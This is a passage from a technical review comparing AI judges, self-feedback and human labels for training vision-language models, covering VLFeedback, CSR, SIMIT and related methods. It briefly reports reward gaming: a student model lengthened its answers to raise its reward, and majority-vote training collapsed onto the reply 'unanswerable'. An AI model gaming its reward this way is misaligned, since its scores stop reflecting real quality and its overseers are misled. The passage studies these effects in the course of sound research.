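| Skywork-VL Reward 7B | 73.5% |

Skywork-VL Reward is Qwen2.5-VL 7B trained further as a judge, so comparing the two rows shows what that training added. The ordinary model gave a gain of 2.0 points, and the trained judge gave 4.3. MathVista's usual test set has 1,000 questions, so 2 points would be only 20 questions and could be partly noise. Training the student to reproduce the preferred answers might also help a little even if the judge chose them badly, and no run used randomly chosen pairs to test this.

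Chris and colleagues report less hallucination too. The rate was 8.7% after MPO, compared with 12.1% after supervised fine-tuning instead. But elsewhere they give 18.4% for supervised fine-tuning, so the size of the reduction is unclear.

VisualPRM tests whether a small judge can improve a larger model's answers without changing the model. To make training data, Wang, Gao and colleagues took step-by-step solutions from InternVL2.5 models and cut each one off after step $i$. A model then completed the solution 16 times, which gave the step a score:

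$$mc_i=\frac{\text{completions that reach the correct answer}}{16}$$

A step counted as correct if $mc_i$ was above zero. This rule is lenient because 16 random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer about 99% of the time. Still, the researchers found that a stricter threshold made the judge worse. They trained the judge on about 400,000 solutions to predict whether each step was correct. To choose among eight answers, it averages the step scores for each answer and picks the answer with the highest average.

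With VisualPRM as the judge, InternVL2.5 78B's average score on seven reasoning benchmarks rose from 46.0 to 51.9. The gains ranged from 0.7 points on MMMU, which has college-level questions from many subjects, to 12.1 on DynaMath, which tests whether a model still solves a mathematics problem when its details change. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 gained more, rising from 32.8 to 41.2.

Training the judge mattered much more than its size. When the 78-billion-parameter InternVL2.5, without training as a judge, selected among the 8-billion-parameter model's answers, the score was only 34.2. It was 33.2 when the untrained 8-billion-parameter model did the selecting and 33.0 with random selection. Both models approved most steps and gave nearly all solutions similar scores, so the scores were little help in choosing an answer.

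Self-consistency, a simple vote that picks the most common final answer among the eight with no judge, did much better than those untrained judges. VisualPRM beat it by only 2.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter student, so voting alone could give roughly 6 of the 8.4 points gained. There is no such comparison for the 78-billion-parameter student, but voting might have given much of its 5.9-point gain too.

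Chen and colleagues got far larger gains. Their 8-billion-parameter judge raised InternVL2.5 38B's score on six benchmarks by 23.12 points, from 48.88 to 72.00. When they reran VisualPRM, it raised the same student by 3.83 points. Wang, Gao and colleagues' own figures for those six benchmarks average out to a gain of 5.6 points, so the same judge and student gave different results in the two groups' tests.

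The larger gain probably doesn't come from a weaker judge. The judge, VRPRM, starts from Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking, a newer reasoning model that may well solve these problems better than the student, InternVL2.5 38B. If the judge can work out the answer, it only has to pick a response that matches. Selection then passes on the judge's ability, much as distillation does, even though the judge has about a fifth of the student's parameters. Reporting how many of the problems the judge solves by itself would help settle whether it is weaker.

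The Qwen team, a leading developer, uses older models as judges in training Qwen3-VL. Rules or programs check answers wherever possible, such as in mathematics. For more open tasks, Qwen2.5-VL 72B or Qwen3 scores each answer against a reference answer. Qwen2.5-VL 72B has fewer parameters than the largest student, which has 235 billion, but it does more computation per token because it uses all of its parameters while the student uses only about 22 billion. The team hasn't published a comparison without this judge, so the judge's contribution is unknown.

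Judge size can still matter when reference answers are available. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B with judges of four sizes from the Qwen2.5 family. These judges read only text, so they can't check an answer against the image.

| Judge | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.6 | 63.0 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.1 | 68.0 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.1 | 72.1 | 85.9 |
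| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.9 | 74.0 | 90.1 |

Training with the smallest judge produced about half the gain of training with the largest on each test. Some of the gain may come from other parts of the method, such as training the student to decide when to use tools, but the differences between the judges suggest that more accurate feedback helped.

### Improving helpfulness

LLaVA-Critic is the main experiment on using peer feedback to make a model more helpful. Xiong and colleagues started from LLaVA-OneVision, an open model with 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions, and trained each version to judge answers. They then used each judge to train the original LLaVA-OneVision model of the same size.

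For every prompt, the student gives five answers. Because judges can favor an answer for its position, the judge compares each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 comparisons. An answer's total score is the sum of its scores in these comparisons minus the sum of its opponents' scores. The answers with the highest and lowest totals form a preference pair for DPO. The researchers ran three rounds, which they estimate would have cost about $690 with GPT-4o as the judge.

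They also tried the ordinary LLaVA-OneVision as its own judge, along with the LLaVA-RLHF reward model, which learned from human preferences. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter student:

| Judge | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | WildVision-Bench | LiveBench | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback training | 90.7 | 54.0 | 77.1 | 3.19 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 98.6 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 3.79 |
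| LLaVA-RLHF reward model | 97.5 | 64.1 | 83.1 | 4.01 |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 100.3 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 3.91 |

The first three benchmarks test open-ended conversation about images. The MMHal-Bench score also reflects how informative the answers are. Higher is better throughout.

The ordinary model, which had not been trained as a judge, gave 82% to 95% of LLaVA-Critic's gain on these four benchmarks. A student can apparently become much more helpful with a judge no better than itself. But some of the gain may not depend on the judge, and a run with randomly chosen pairs would show how much. Yu and colleagues' whole-answer grades come close to such a test for hallucination, since they were nearly uninformative, and they barely changed the student.

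LLaVA-RLHF also provides a true case of feedback from a smaller model to a larger one. Its model has 13 billion parameters and belongs to an older generation, yet its reward model raised the 72-billion-parameter student from 93.5 to 103.2 on LLaVA-in-the-Wild and from 51.7 to 65.2 on WildVision-Bench. With LLaVA-Critic 72B as the judge, the same student reached 104.4 and 70.0. The smaller judge produced 89% of the gain that the larger judge did on the first benchmark and 74% on the second.

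The LLaVA-RLHF reward model did little to reduce hallucination in the large student, raising its MMHal-Bench score only from 3.61 to 3.67, while LLaVA-Critic 72B raised it to 3.77. But the 7-billion-parameter student got its best score on this benchmark with the LLaVA-RLHF reward model. A judge may be accurate enough to correct a weaker student's mistakes but miss a stronger student's subtler ones, though two students are too few to establish this.

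A different comparison shows that students improve mainly on what the judge measures. Xiong and colleagues set their own method beside Yu and colleagues', with LLaVA-1.5 7B as the student in both cases:

| Training | WildVision-Bench | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 1.94 |
| Claim checks by LLaVA-NeXT | 19.2 | 3.04 |
| Comparisons by LLaVA-Critic | 29.2 | 2.07 |

Training on counts of false claims greatly reduced the student's hallucination but did not make it more helpful on WildVision-Bench. Training on comparisons of overall quality, as LLaVA-Critic did, made the student more helpful but did not greatly reduce hallucination. LLaVA-Critic used 9,400 prompts against the other method's 33,800, which could explain part of the difference in hallucination but not its lead on WildVision-Bench.

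*You Only Judge Once* (2026) found a similar split between helpfulness and other abilities. Its judge scores four answers together, relative to one another, and the student, Molmo2 4B, trains on these scores with GRPO. The student gained 5.6 points on WildVision-Bench and performed about as well as before on 24 standard benchmarks with multiple-choice or short answers.

### Why a student can overtake its labeler

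A student can become better than its labeler partly because a labeler can check claims more reliably than it writes descriptions. In human evaluation, LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated in 53.4% of its own answers, but its verdicts were accurate enough to train a student that hallucinated in 44.5%. The student trained on its own text, so it didn't learn to imitate the mistakes the labeler makes when writing descriptions.

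A simple calculation shows how even an unreliable judge can help. Suppose the student gives two independent answers to a question, each correct with probability $p$. If one is right and one wrong, the judge picks the right one with probability $a$. The chosen answer is then correct with probability

$$p^2+2p(1-p)a,$$

which is an improvement over $p$ of

$$2p(1-p)\left(a-\tfrac12\right).$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 0.7, accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The same judge adds only 3.6 points if the student is already right 90% of the time, because few pairs then contain one right and one wrong answer. The judge only has to pick the right answer more than half the time, even if it couldn't produce that answer itself. If it shares the student's mistakes and $a$ falls below 0.5, selection makes the answers worse.

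Training can then make the student produce the selected kind of answer more often. If the student learned to match the 60% achieved by selection, another round with an equally accurate judge could raise that to about 70%. In practice, the judge may become less accurate as the student makes fewer obvious mistakes.

Training can also average out random errors in the labels. Suppose the labeler marks the better of two answers correctly with probability $q$, and its errors are unrelated to anything the student can recognize. Let $m$ be the difference $\beta h(\text{better})-\beta h(\text{worse})$ from the DPO loss. Averaged over many similar pairs, that loss is

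$$-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m),$$

and it is lowest when

$$m=\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If the labels are right 70% of the time, the best value of $m$ is about 0.85. Because this value is positive, the student shifts toward the better answer in every such pair, including the 30% that the labeler got wrong. This works only if the student learns a general pattern instead of memorizing each label.

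Feedback may also draw out abilities that the student already has. Best-of-N selection only works if at least one of the student's answers is correct, so VisualPRM's gains show that InternVL2.5 could already solve many problems it got wrong on a single try. Skywork R1V2 hints that the same is true in training. Chris and colleagues got their best results by updating only the small connector between the image encoder and the language model. The student scored 74.0% on MathVista this way, compared with 72.0% when they also updated the language model. The reasoning ability must already have been in the language model, and the visual information in the encoder's output.

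### Help from stronger models and reference answers

Most of these judges are small but learned from stronger sources. GPT-4o scored about 73,000 answers for LLaVA-Critic's training set, and GPT-4V or people supplied the preferences for about 40,000 more comparisons. Skywork-VL Reward learned from LLaVA-Critic's data and about 50,000 human comparisons on reasoning problems. GPT-4o also rewrote preferred answers that an early version of Skywork-VL Reward had scored poorly.

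The VRPRM judge first learned to imitate reasoning written by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. A small judge can pass on some of what it learned from such a teacher, so its parameter count is a poor measure of how much ability the student gets from other models.

A further problem with Xiong and colleagues' results is that GPT-4o scored answers for LLaVA-Critic using instructions from several benchmarks, including LLaVA-in-the-Wild and WildVision-Bench, which themselves use GPT models as graders. The training questions did not overlap with the benchmarks, but a judge that predicts GPT-4o's scores can still teach a student to write answers that GPT graders score highly, even where people would disagree. This can't explain LLaVA-RLHF's gains as easily, because its reward model learned from people.

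Untrained judges better show what small models can do without such help, and their results depend on the task. Their feedback produced most of the gain in conversation, about half in Skywork's MathVista experiment, and almost none when they selected solutions to reasoning problems. One plausible reason is that a weak judge can recognize a clearer or more complete reply, but finding a wrong step requires following the whole argument. The models and methods also differ, so this pattern needs to be tested with the same judge and student on all three tasks.

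VisualPRM's step labels depend on knowing each problem's correct answer, although the finished judge doesn't need it. The Qwen judges receive a reference answer every time they score one of these open tasks. Scoring with a reference answer, like scoring with a rubric, is easier than checking the image itself, so success at it is weak evidence that a model can judge images when no reference answer exists.

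None of these experiments included the training run on true labels needed to calculate the performance gap recovered. The ceiling is easier to measure when the task is to select among sampled answers, because researchers can check which answer is best. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) tests judges on 16 answers per prompt from students with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and compares their choices with controls that range from random selection to an oracle that always picks the best answer.

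If random selection were right 50% of the time, the judge 58% and the oracle 70%, the judge would recover 8 of the 20 available percentage points, or 40%. Training needs an equivalent comparison that uses the same prompts and sampled answers, but with preference labels that people have carefully verified.

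## Can a vision-language model improve on its own feedback?

In self-feedback, the labeler has no knowledge that the student lacks. Yu and colleagues tested this by having OmniLMM check the claims in its own answers, using the same procedure and number of rounds as in their main experiment.

| Measure | OmniLMM | After self-feedback | GPT-4V (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with a hallucination | 19.4% | 4.5% | 13.6% |
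| MHumanEval, answers with a hallucination | 52.7% | 35.6% | 45.9% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 36.5% | 32.3% | 28.1% |
| AMBER, yes-or-no questions answered correctly | 86.5% | 88.0% | 83.4% |
| MMStar, general ability | 39.7 | 40.9 | 50.4 |

On MHumanEval, people found hallucinations in 77 of OmniLMM's 146 answers before training and in 52 after it. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The trained model's lead over GPT-4V, which hallucinated in 67 answers, is smaller and therefore less certain. On MMHal-Bench's short questions, only about 4 fewer of the 96 answers contained hallucinations after training, which suggests that most of the improvement was in long descriptions.

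GPT-4V also remained the more useful model. In Yu and colleagues' comparison of overall answer quality, OmniLMM's win rate against GPT-4V rose from 18.5% to 28.3%, still below the 50% that would mean a tie.

### Choosing among its own answers

DPO leaves behind a way to score new answers, namely by how much more likely training has made them. Yu and colleagues use this for best-of-N selection. Their score for an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is

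$$r(y)=\frac{\beta}{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Without the division by $T$, the score tends to favor short answers. If training lowered the log-probability of each token by 0.02 in a 50-token answer and by 0.015 in a 100-token answer, the totals would be −1.0 and −1.5. The shorter answer would score higher, although the longer one did better per token. When the researchers used the score to pick the best of 64 answers from LLaVA-1.5 7B, the chosen answers were 7.7 words shorter than usual without the division and 3.9 words longer than usual with it.

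Picking the best of 16 answers lowered the trained OmniLMM's hallucination rate from 35.6% to 29.5% on MHumanEval and from 32.3% to 26.0% on MMHal-Bench. These drops amount to nine and six answers, so they could be due to chance. The rate on Object HalBench stayed at 4.5%.

Choosing answers by the same score also reduced hallucination for two other models, LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. This worked better than choosing the answer to which OmniLMM assigned the highest probability, so the score apparently measures more than fluency. But it generalizes from the verdicts used in training, including any consistent mistakes in them, and adds no new judgment of the image.

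### Adding an outside score for the image

A model's confidence in its own text can reflect the wording more than the picture. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, therefore combine that confidence with a score from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image. Their method, Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR), works like this:

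1. The student writes several candidates for the next sentence of its answer.
2. Each candidate $s$ gets a text score $R_T(s)$, the product of the probabilities that the student gave its tokens.
3. CLIP converts the image and the sentence into vectors. The image score $R_I(s)$ is 100 times the cosine of the angle between them, or zero if the cosine is negative.
4. The two scores form a weighted sum, $R(s)=\lambda R_I(s)+(1-\lambda)R_T(s)$, with $\lambda=0.9$.
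5. The student continues from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring sentences until the answers are complete.
6. The answers with the highest and lowest total scores form a preference pair for DPO. The next round uses the same 13,000 or so prompts with the updated student.

The results are for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. Each average covers 12 benchmark scores, converted to a 100-point scale. A higher average is better, but for CHAIR_s lower is better.

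| Round | 7B average | 7B CHAIR_s | 13B average | 13B CHAIR_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.6 | 48.8% | 68.1 | 48.3% |
| 1 | 71.0 | 26.6% | 71.0 | 36.0% |
| 2 | 71.7 | 23.0% | 71.0 | 36.0% |
| 3 | 72.1 | 21.0% | 72.0 | 28.0% |
| 4 | 72.2 | 19.0% | 71.8 | 27.4% |
| 5 | 72.4 | 18.3% | 71.7 | 28.0% |

The first round produced about three quarters of the smaller student's total gain. The larger student did best after round three and then got slightly worse. More than half of the smaller student's gain came from the two CHAIR scores in the average, which don't penalize omissions. Measuring how much the descriptions improved would require a comparison at equal object coverage.

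Zhou and colleagues also tried each score separately. The 7B student's average rose to only 68.5 with the text score alone and 67.5 with the image score alone, compared with 72.4 with both. This is strange, because the image score already has 90% of the weight in the combined version. As written, the formula would also give the text score almost no influence, since $R_T$ can't exceed 1 while $R_I$ can reach 100. The total rewards they report are only about 0.5, so their software probably rescales the scores.

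Most of the drop in hallucination may not require the image score. In a comparison run without CLIP, the 7B student chose the better of two of its own answers. Its CHAIR_s fell to 24.0%, close to CSR's 21.0% after three rounds. But its score for open-ended conversation on LLaVA-in-the-Wild fell from 63.4 to 61.2, while CSR raised it to 71.1. CLIP reduced hallucination more for the 13B student, whose CHAIR_s was 28.0% with CLIP and 37.0% without it.

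The result of that comparison run is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' finding that grades for whole answers barely changed the student. The two groups used different prompts and benchmarks, and choosing between two answers may be easier than grading each one.

Zhou and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using the image score. In a simplified linear model, the highest-scoring answer is the student's own prediction plus an extra term that points toward the image's features:

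$$y_w=\hat y+c\,v$$

Here $\hat y$ is the student's prediction, $v$ is the image features, and $c$ increases with the weight on the image score. The paper proves that some positive weight reduces the error if the right answer depends mainly on the image and the student relies mainly on the text. The proof doesn't cover a student that already uses the image well, and the extra term could harm such a student.

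### Taking the image away

Another way to check a description is to see whether it can replace the image. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, have the student write a description $c$ of everything relevant to a question $q$, followed by its reasoning and an answer. The student then tries to answer the same question from the description alone. The description earns the reward

$$r_{\text{visual}}=\mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(c,q)=a^*\big]$$

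where $f_\theta(c,q)$ is the student's answer without the image and $a^*$ is the correct answer. A second reward covers the answer that the student gave with the image in view. Both rewards also include a small bonus for following the required format. The method calculates GRPO advantages separately for the two rewards and then gives them equal weight.

Both rewards require known correct answers, so this isn't pure self-feedback. To measure what the description reward adds, Li and colleagues also trained each student on the same 47,000 examples with only the answer reward. These are average scores on seven benchmarks:

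| Student | Before training | Answer reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL 7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

For the two Qwen students, most of the gain came from the correct answers. The description reward helped MiMo-VL more, but nearly half of its extra gain came from one benchmark on estimating numbers, where the score rose from 33.5 to 44.6.

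The reward shows that a description is enough to answer the question, but not that it's accurate. A description can pass just by including the answer, and the reward doesn't penalize false details that don't affect the answer. A lucky guess also passes, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

Li and colleagues measured how often students answered correctly after writing an insufficient description. To test sufficiency, Gemini 2.5 Flash, an outside model, tried to answer from each description. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the published rates on the seven benchmarks average 8.7% both with and without the description reward. For the 3B student, they average 8.4% with the reward and 9.1% without it. The averages printed in the paper are higher and don't match the individual rates. So there is little evidence that the reward made the larger student rely less on guesses from the text.

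Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Alignment in LVLMs with Debiased Self-Judgment*, remove the image for a different purpose, which is to measure the student's bias toward plausible wording. They ask the student "Is the description accurate?" and record its score for "yes" before it answers. On 500 photographs, this score was moderately correlated with the share of facts in the description that were correct. But it was also correlated with the student's score for the same text without the image, so they subtract part of the second score:

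$$S=(1+\alpha)\,S_{\text{image}}-\alpha\,S_{\text{no image}}$$

Suppose the student judges two sentences about a plate of broccoli. "There is a fork" scores 10 with the image and 9.5 without it, while "There is broccoli" scores 9.8 and 6. The fork sentence has the higher raw score. With $\alpha=1$, the corrected scores are 10.5 and 13.6, so the broccoli sentence ranks first because the image raised its score more.

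Yang and colleagues first used the corrected score to choose each sentence while LLaVA-1.5 wrote a caption. CHAIR_s was 24.4% with random choice, 19.0% with the raw score and 15.2% with the corrected one, so the raw self-judgment was already useful and removing the text bias improved it further. The same approach with the question "Is the response unsafe?" lowered the average success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 73.1% to 19.3%.

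They also trained the 7B student on about 6,000 preference pairs made with this score, which lowered CHAIR_s from 48.8% to 27.1%. They report 30.6% for CSR, but Zhou and colleagues report 26.6% after one round and 21.0% after three, so it isn't clear which method is better. The result still shows that a student can reduce its measured hallucination a lot without CLIP or correct answers.

### Using consistency in place of correct answers

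Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency*, use the student to write new training questions. They first train it to produce a question and answer from an image, and to reconstruct either one from the other. It then writes questions and answers for a million unlabeled images. For each image, the student answers its own question $Q$ again, giving $A'$, and reconstructs the question from its original answer $A$, giving $Q'$. The consistency score is

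$$S=\sqrt{\text{sim}(Q,Q')\times\text{sim}(A,A')}$$

where sim measures how similar two texts are. The researchers add the most consistent 20% of the examples to the original training data and retrain the student. They also tried other selections with LLaVA-1.5 7B:

| Added examples | GQA | ScienceQA | MM-Vet | LLaVA-in-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 66.8 | 30.5 | 63.4 |
| Most consistent 5% | 62.9 | 67.5 | 32.4 | 63.6 |
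| Most consistent 20% | 63.4 | 67.7 | 33.1 | 66.9 |
| Most consistent 50% | 63.0 | 68.8 | 30.4 | 62.8 |
| All | 62.9 | 67.5 | 30.7 | 63.7 |
| Least consistent 20% | 62.9 | 66.7 | 30.4 | 64.4 |

Filtering seems to help, but the results are noisy. On LLaVA-in-the-Wild, which has only 60 questions, the least consistent examples gave a better score than the most consistent 5%. Human ratings suggest that the filter improves quality less than GPT-4o's ratings indicate. GPT-4o rated 85.3% of the retained examples and 59.9% of the excluded ones as correct, while human volunteers rated 89% and 83% as correct.

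A consistent example can still be false. If the student invents a bench and asks what the woman is sitting on, the question makes the student more likely to answer "a bench" again.

Agreement among several answers has the same weakness. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on questions without known answers by rewarding whichever answer is most common among its samples. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote among five independent answers is right 68% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time, so training on it makes the model worse.

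*SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports an extreme case on VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photographs. The model was BAGEL, which has 7 billion parameters and can both interpret and generate images. BAGEL often replied "unanswerable" to questions that had an answer, and this was the most common reply in 99.2% of TTRL's training steps. In most steps, all the replies received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. Of the few steps that did change the model, 79.3% made "unanswerable" more likely.

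Under GRPO, this can strongly penalize a correct minority. If 30 of 32 replies are "unanswerable" and the other two are correct, each "unanswerable" gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of about +0.26, while each correct reply gets a reward of 0 and an advantage of about −3.87. The model would maximize the agreement reward by replying "unanswerable" every time, whatever the image showed.

Kaya and colleagues' own method, SIMIT, avoids this by setting the answer before the image exists. Given a test question, BAGEL generates similar questions with answers and describes an image to fit each one. It then generates the image directly or writes instructions for a drawing program, a method that is more reliable for charts and diagrams. BAGEL checks whether the image matches the description and discards examples that are too easy or too hard. It can train further on the rest or receive them as examples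 in its prompt.

Claude Sonnet 5, acting as an outside evaluator, judged 12% of SIMIT's training answers wrong, compared with 33% to 38% for the methods based on agreement or self-judgment. Across 17 benchmarks, SIMIT's average relative improvement was 6.98% with examples in the prompt and 6.39% with training. The average was 2.07% for the best of the other training methods and 0.87% for one in which BAGEL judged its own answers.

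A few benchmarks account for much of SIMIT's gain. With examples in the prompt, the score on the captioning benchmark NoCaps rose by 53.9%, which contributes 3.2 points of the 6.98-point gain. That score measures how closely a caption matches human captions, so BAGEL may have learned to match their style as well as to describe images better.

### Where the improvement comes from

A model's feedback on its own answers can make them agree better with what it already detects in an image, but it can't add facts the model has no way of detecting. OmniLMM's results fit this explanation. Training on its own feedback greatly reduced hallucination in its descriptions but only slightly raised its accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions, as also happened with the student model trained on LLaVA-NeXT's feedback.

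The difference between the error rates for writing and checking doesn't prove this by itself, because errors add up across the claims in an answer. If each claim in a ten-claim answer has a 95% chance of being right, about 40% of answers will contain an error. The stronger evidence is that using OmniLMM's verdicts as feedback reduced the hallucinations that people found. Any preference OmniLMM had for its own writing mattered less because it had written both answers in each pair.

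Most of the other methods get some help from outside the student:

| Method | What the student provides | What comes from outside, apart from the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OmniLMM's self-feedback | Answers and verdicts on claims | A language model that splits answers into claims |
| CSR | Answers and their probabilities | CLIP's image scores |
| Vision-SR1 | Descriptions and answers | Correct answers |
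| Debiased self-judgment | Answers and verdicts with and without the image | Nothing |
| Triangular consistency | Questions, answers and reconstructions | New images and small models that compare texts |
| SIMIT | Questions, answers, images and checks | Drawing programs |

CLIP's feedback is only partly independent of LLaVA-1.5, because LLaVA-1.5's image encoder is itself a CLIP encoder. CLIP's score may therefore miss the same visual details. But CLIP compares the image directly with a sentence, without the language model's tendency to continue a caption in the usual way. Its score can correct errors caused by that tendency, even if it can't correct errors in the encoder.

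A drawing program can supply accurate images that the student may be unable to draw. If BAGEL requests a pentagon inside a circle, the program calculates where the corners go. The answer can still be wrong if BAGEL gave the wrong instructions.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that help improve themselves, most of them about language models. It ranks sources of feedback from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's unaided assessment of itself, and concludes that the strongest improvements come from the most reliable feedback. The image experiments fit this ranking only roughly. OmniLMM improved a lot from its own feedback, probably because it checked short claims against the image instead of giving a general opinion of its work.

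### Why the gains shrink over repeated rounds

Each successful round removes some of the errors that the student can recognize, so its next answers differ less in quality. In CSR, the preferred answers scored on average 0.033 higher than the rejected ones in the first round, and 0.025 to 0.027 higher in later rounds. More sampling may still find useful pairs, but a growing share of the remaining errors are ones the score can't detect.

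Deng and colleagues also saw smaller gains in a second round, even though they used new images. LLaVA-1.5 7B gained 2.6 points on MM-Vet and 3.5 on LLaVA-in-the-Wild in the first round. In the second, it gained only 0.8 more on each, and its GQA score fell by 0.1. They suggest that new images help less once the student has learned most of what it can from unlabeled images.

Repeated training can fail even when the feedback is accurate. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained language models to write code, with a program grading each attempt. In one run, the share of tasks that a 7-billion-parameter model solved on its first try rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Other runs showed the same rise and fall, and replacing the original algorithm with GRPO did not prevent it. Lin suggests that the model narrowed its behavior around patterns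 that had earned rewards and lost more general skills. These experiments involved neither images nor self-feedback, so they show only that a collapse can have causes other than a poor judge.

After ten stages with the original algorithm, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 22.2% of tasks when each stage of training stopped soon after its peak, and 11.8% otherwise. Identifying the peak requires the grading program, and a student that relies on its own verdicts has no equally reliable signal. For example, the 13B student's decline after CSR's third round is visible only in benchmarks with answers from outside the model.

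## Are human corrections better than AI feedback?

In a direct comparison that Yu and colleagues ran for their RLAIF-V project, LLaVA-1.5 7B hallucinated in 28.5% of its Object HalBench answers after training on human corrections, and in 10.1% after training on an open model's feedback on the same prompts. The people had corrected other models' answers, while the open model compared LLaVA-1.5's own. That difference, rather than better judgment by the open model, probably explains most of the gap.

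*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) classifies preference data by who or what supplies the judgment, and by whether each pair of answers comes from ranking existing answers or editing one of them. A third difference, which model wrote the answers, matters at least as much.

### People as labelers

LLaVA-RLHF came first, in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers paid $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons, or $0.30 each. Crowdworkers saw two answers from the model being trained and chose the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if they saw no difference in hallucinations. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used its scores to train the original model with PPO.

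The reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, so Sun and colleagues gave it facts about the image. These were five human-written captions for most questions and human-written explanations of the correct answer for others. The researchers also penalized long answers, and wrong answers to questions with a known solution.

With the ordinary reward model, the 7-billion-parameter student's score on LLaVA-Bench, a conversation test, rose from 86.3 to 93.4, but its MMHal-Bench score stayed at 1.8 out of 6. With the added facts and penalties, the scores were 94.1 and 2.1. Sun and colleagues explain that the student had raised its reward by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. The experiment didn't test the captions and the length penalty separately, so it isn't clear which helped.

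In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rewrite only the false segments of an answer instead of choosing between two answers. Choosing between long answers is hard because they often have different strengths and errors, and the choice doesn't show the student the correct answer. The 1,400 corrected answers average 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. Of these corrections, 41% concern objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

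Each original answer and its corrected version form a preference pair. To concentrate training on the corrections, Yu, Yao and colleagues replace the log-probability in the DPO loss with a weighted average, a method they call dense direct preference optimization:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\in u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{i\in c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big],\qquad N=|u|+\gamma|c|$$

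Here $u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $c$ is the set of corrected ones, and $p$ is the probability of each token given the input and the preceding tokens. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 5. If 8 of an answer's 80 tokens are corrected, they have 10% of the weight in a plain average and 36% in this weighted average.

The student was Muffin, which has a 13-billion-parameter language model. Its hallucination rate fell from 50.5% to 12.2% on Object HalBench and from 74.7% to 55.5% on MHumanEval. In late 2023, its new rate was about the same as GPT-4V's on Object HalBench but higher on MHumanEval, although GPT-4V named about twice as many objects per answer.

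The corrections account for only part of this improvement. The researchers also trained Muffin on VQAv2, a large collection of questions about images with human answers, and this alone produced half of the total drop in the MHumanEval rate, bringing it to 65.1%. The corrections had a much larger effect on invented objects, which appeared in 34.3% of answers after the VQAv2 training and 21.9% after the full method.

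The weighting itself made little difference. With ordinary DPO, the MHumanEval rate was 57.5%, only three more answers out of 146. One likely reason is that ordinary DPO already concentrates on the differences between two answers. Any text before the first correction is identical in both, so its contribution to the loss cancels.

Yu, Yao and colleagues also found that Muffin's hallucination fell about as much with 200 corrections as with ten times as many comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF. But according to their paper, people corrected answers written by Muffin, while the answers compared in LLaVA-RLHF came from a LLaVA model. Corrections may be more informative than comparisons, or Muffin may have learned more from its own mistakes.

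### GPT-4V as labeler

The same month, *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version of VLFeedback, which replaces the annotators with GPT-4V. For each prompt, four models from a pool of twelve each write an answer. GPT-4V rates the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and in each pair the answer with the higher average rating counts as the better one. On 200 pairs from the later version, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other.

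| Dataset | Judgment | Models that wrote the answers | Size | Labeling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | Human choice between two answers | The student's starting version | 10,000 comparisons | $3,000 |
| RLHF-V | Human corrections | Muffin and others | 1,400 corrected answers | No figure |
| VLFeedback (2024) | GPT-4V ratings | Twelve models | 82,400 prompts, 399,400 pairs | About $330 |

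The last cost comes from Li and colleagues' estimate of $0.004 per prompt. At that price, GPT-4V could rate four answers to each of 75 prompts for the cost of one human comparison.

Li, Xie and colleagues compared RLHF-V's human corrections with GPT-4V's ratings by training Qwen-VL-Chat on 1,400 pairs from each. The corrections reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered scores on MM-Vet and on MME's reasoning tasks. The ratings raised scores on MM-Vet and on MME's perception tasks but left hallucination about the same. Each dataset improved roughly what its labelers had looked for, since the human annotators corrected only hallucinations while GPT-4V also rated helpfulness. So the comparison doesn't show which labeler was more accurate.

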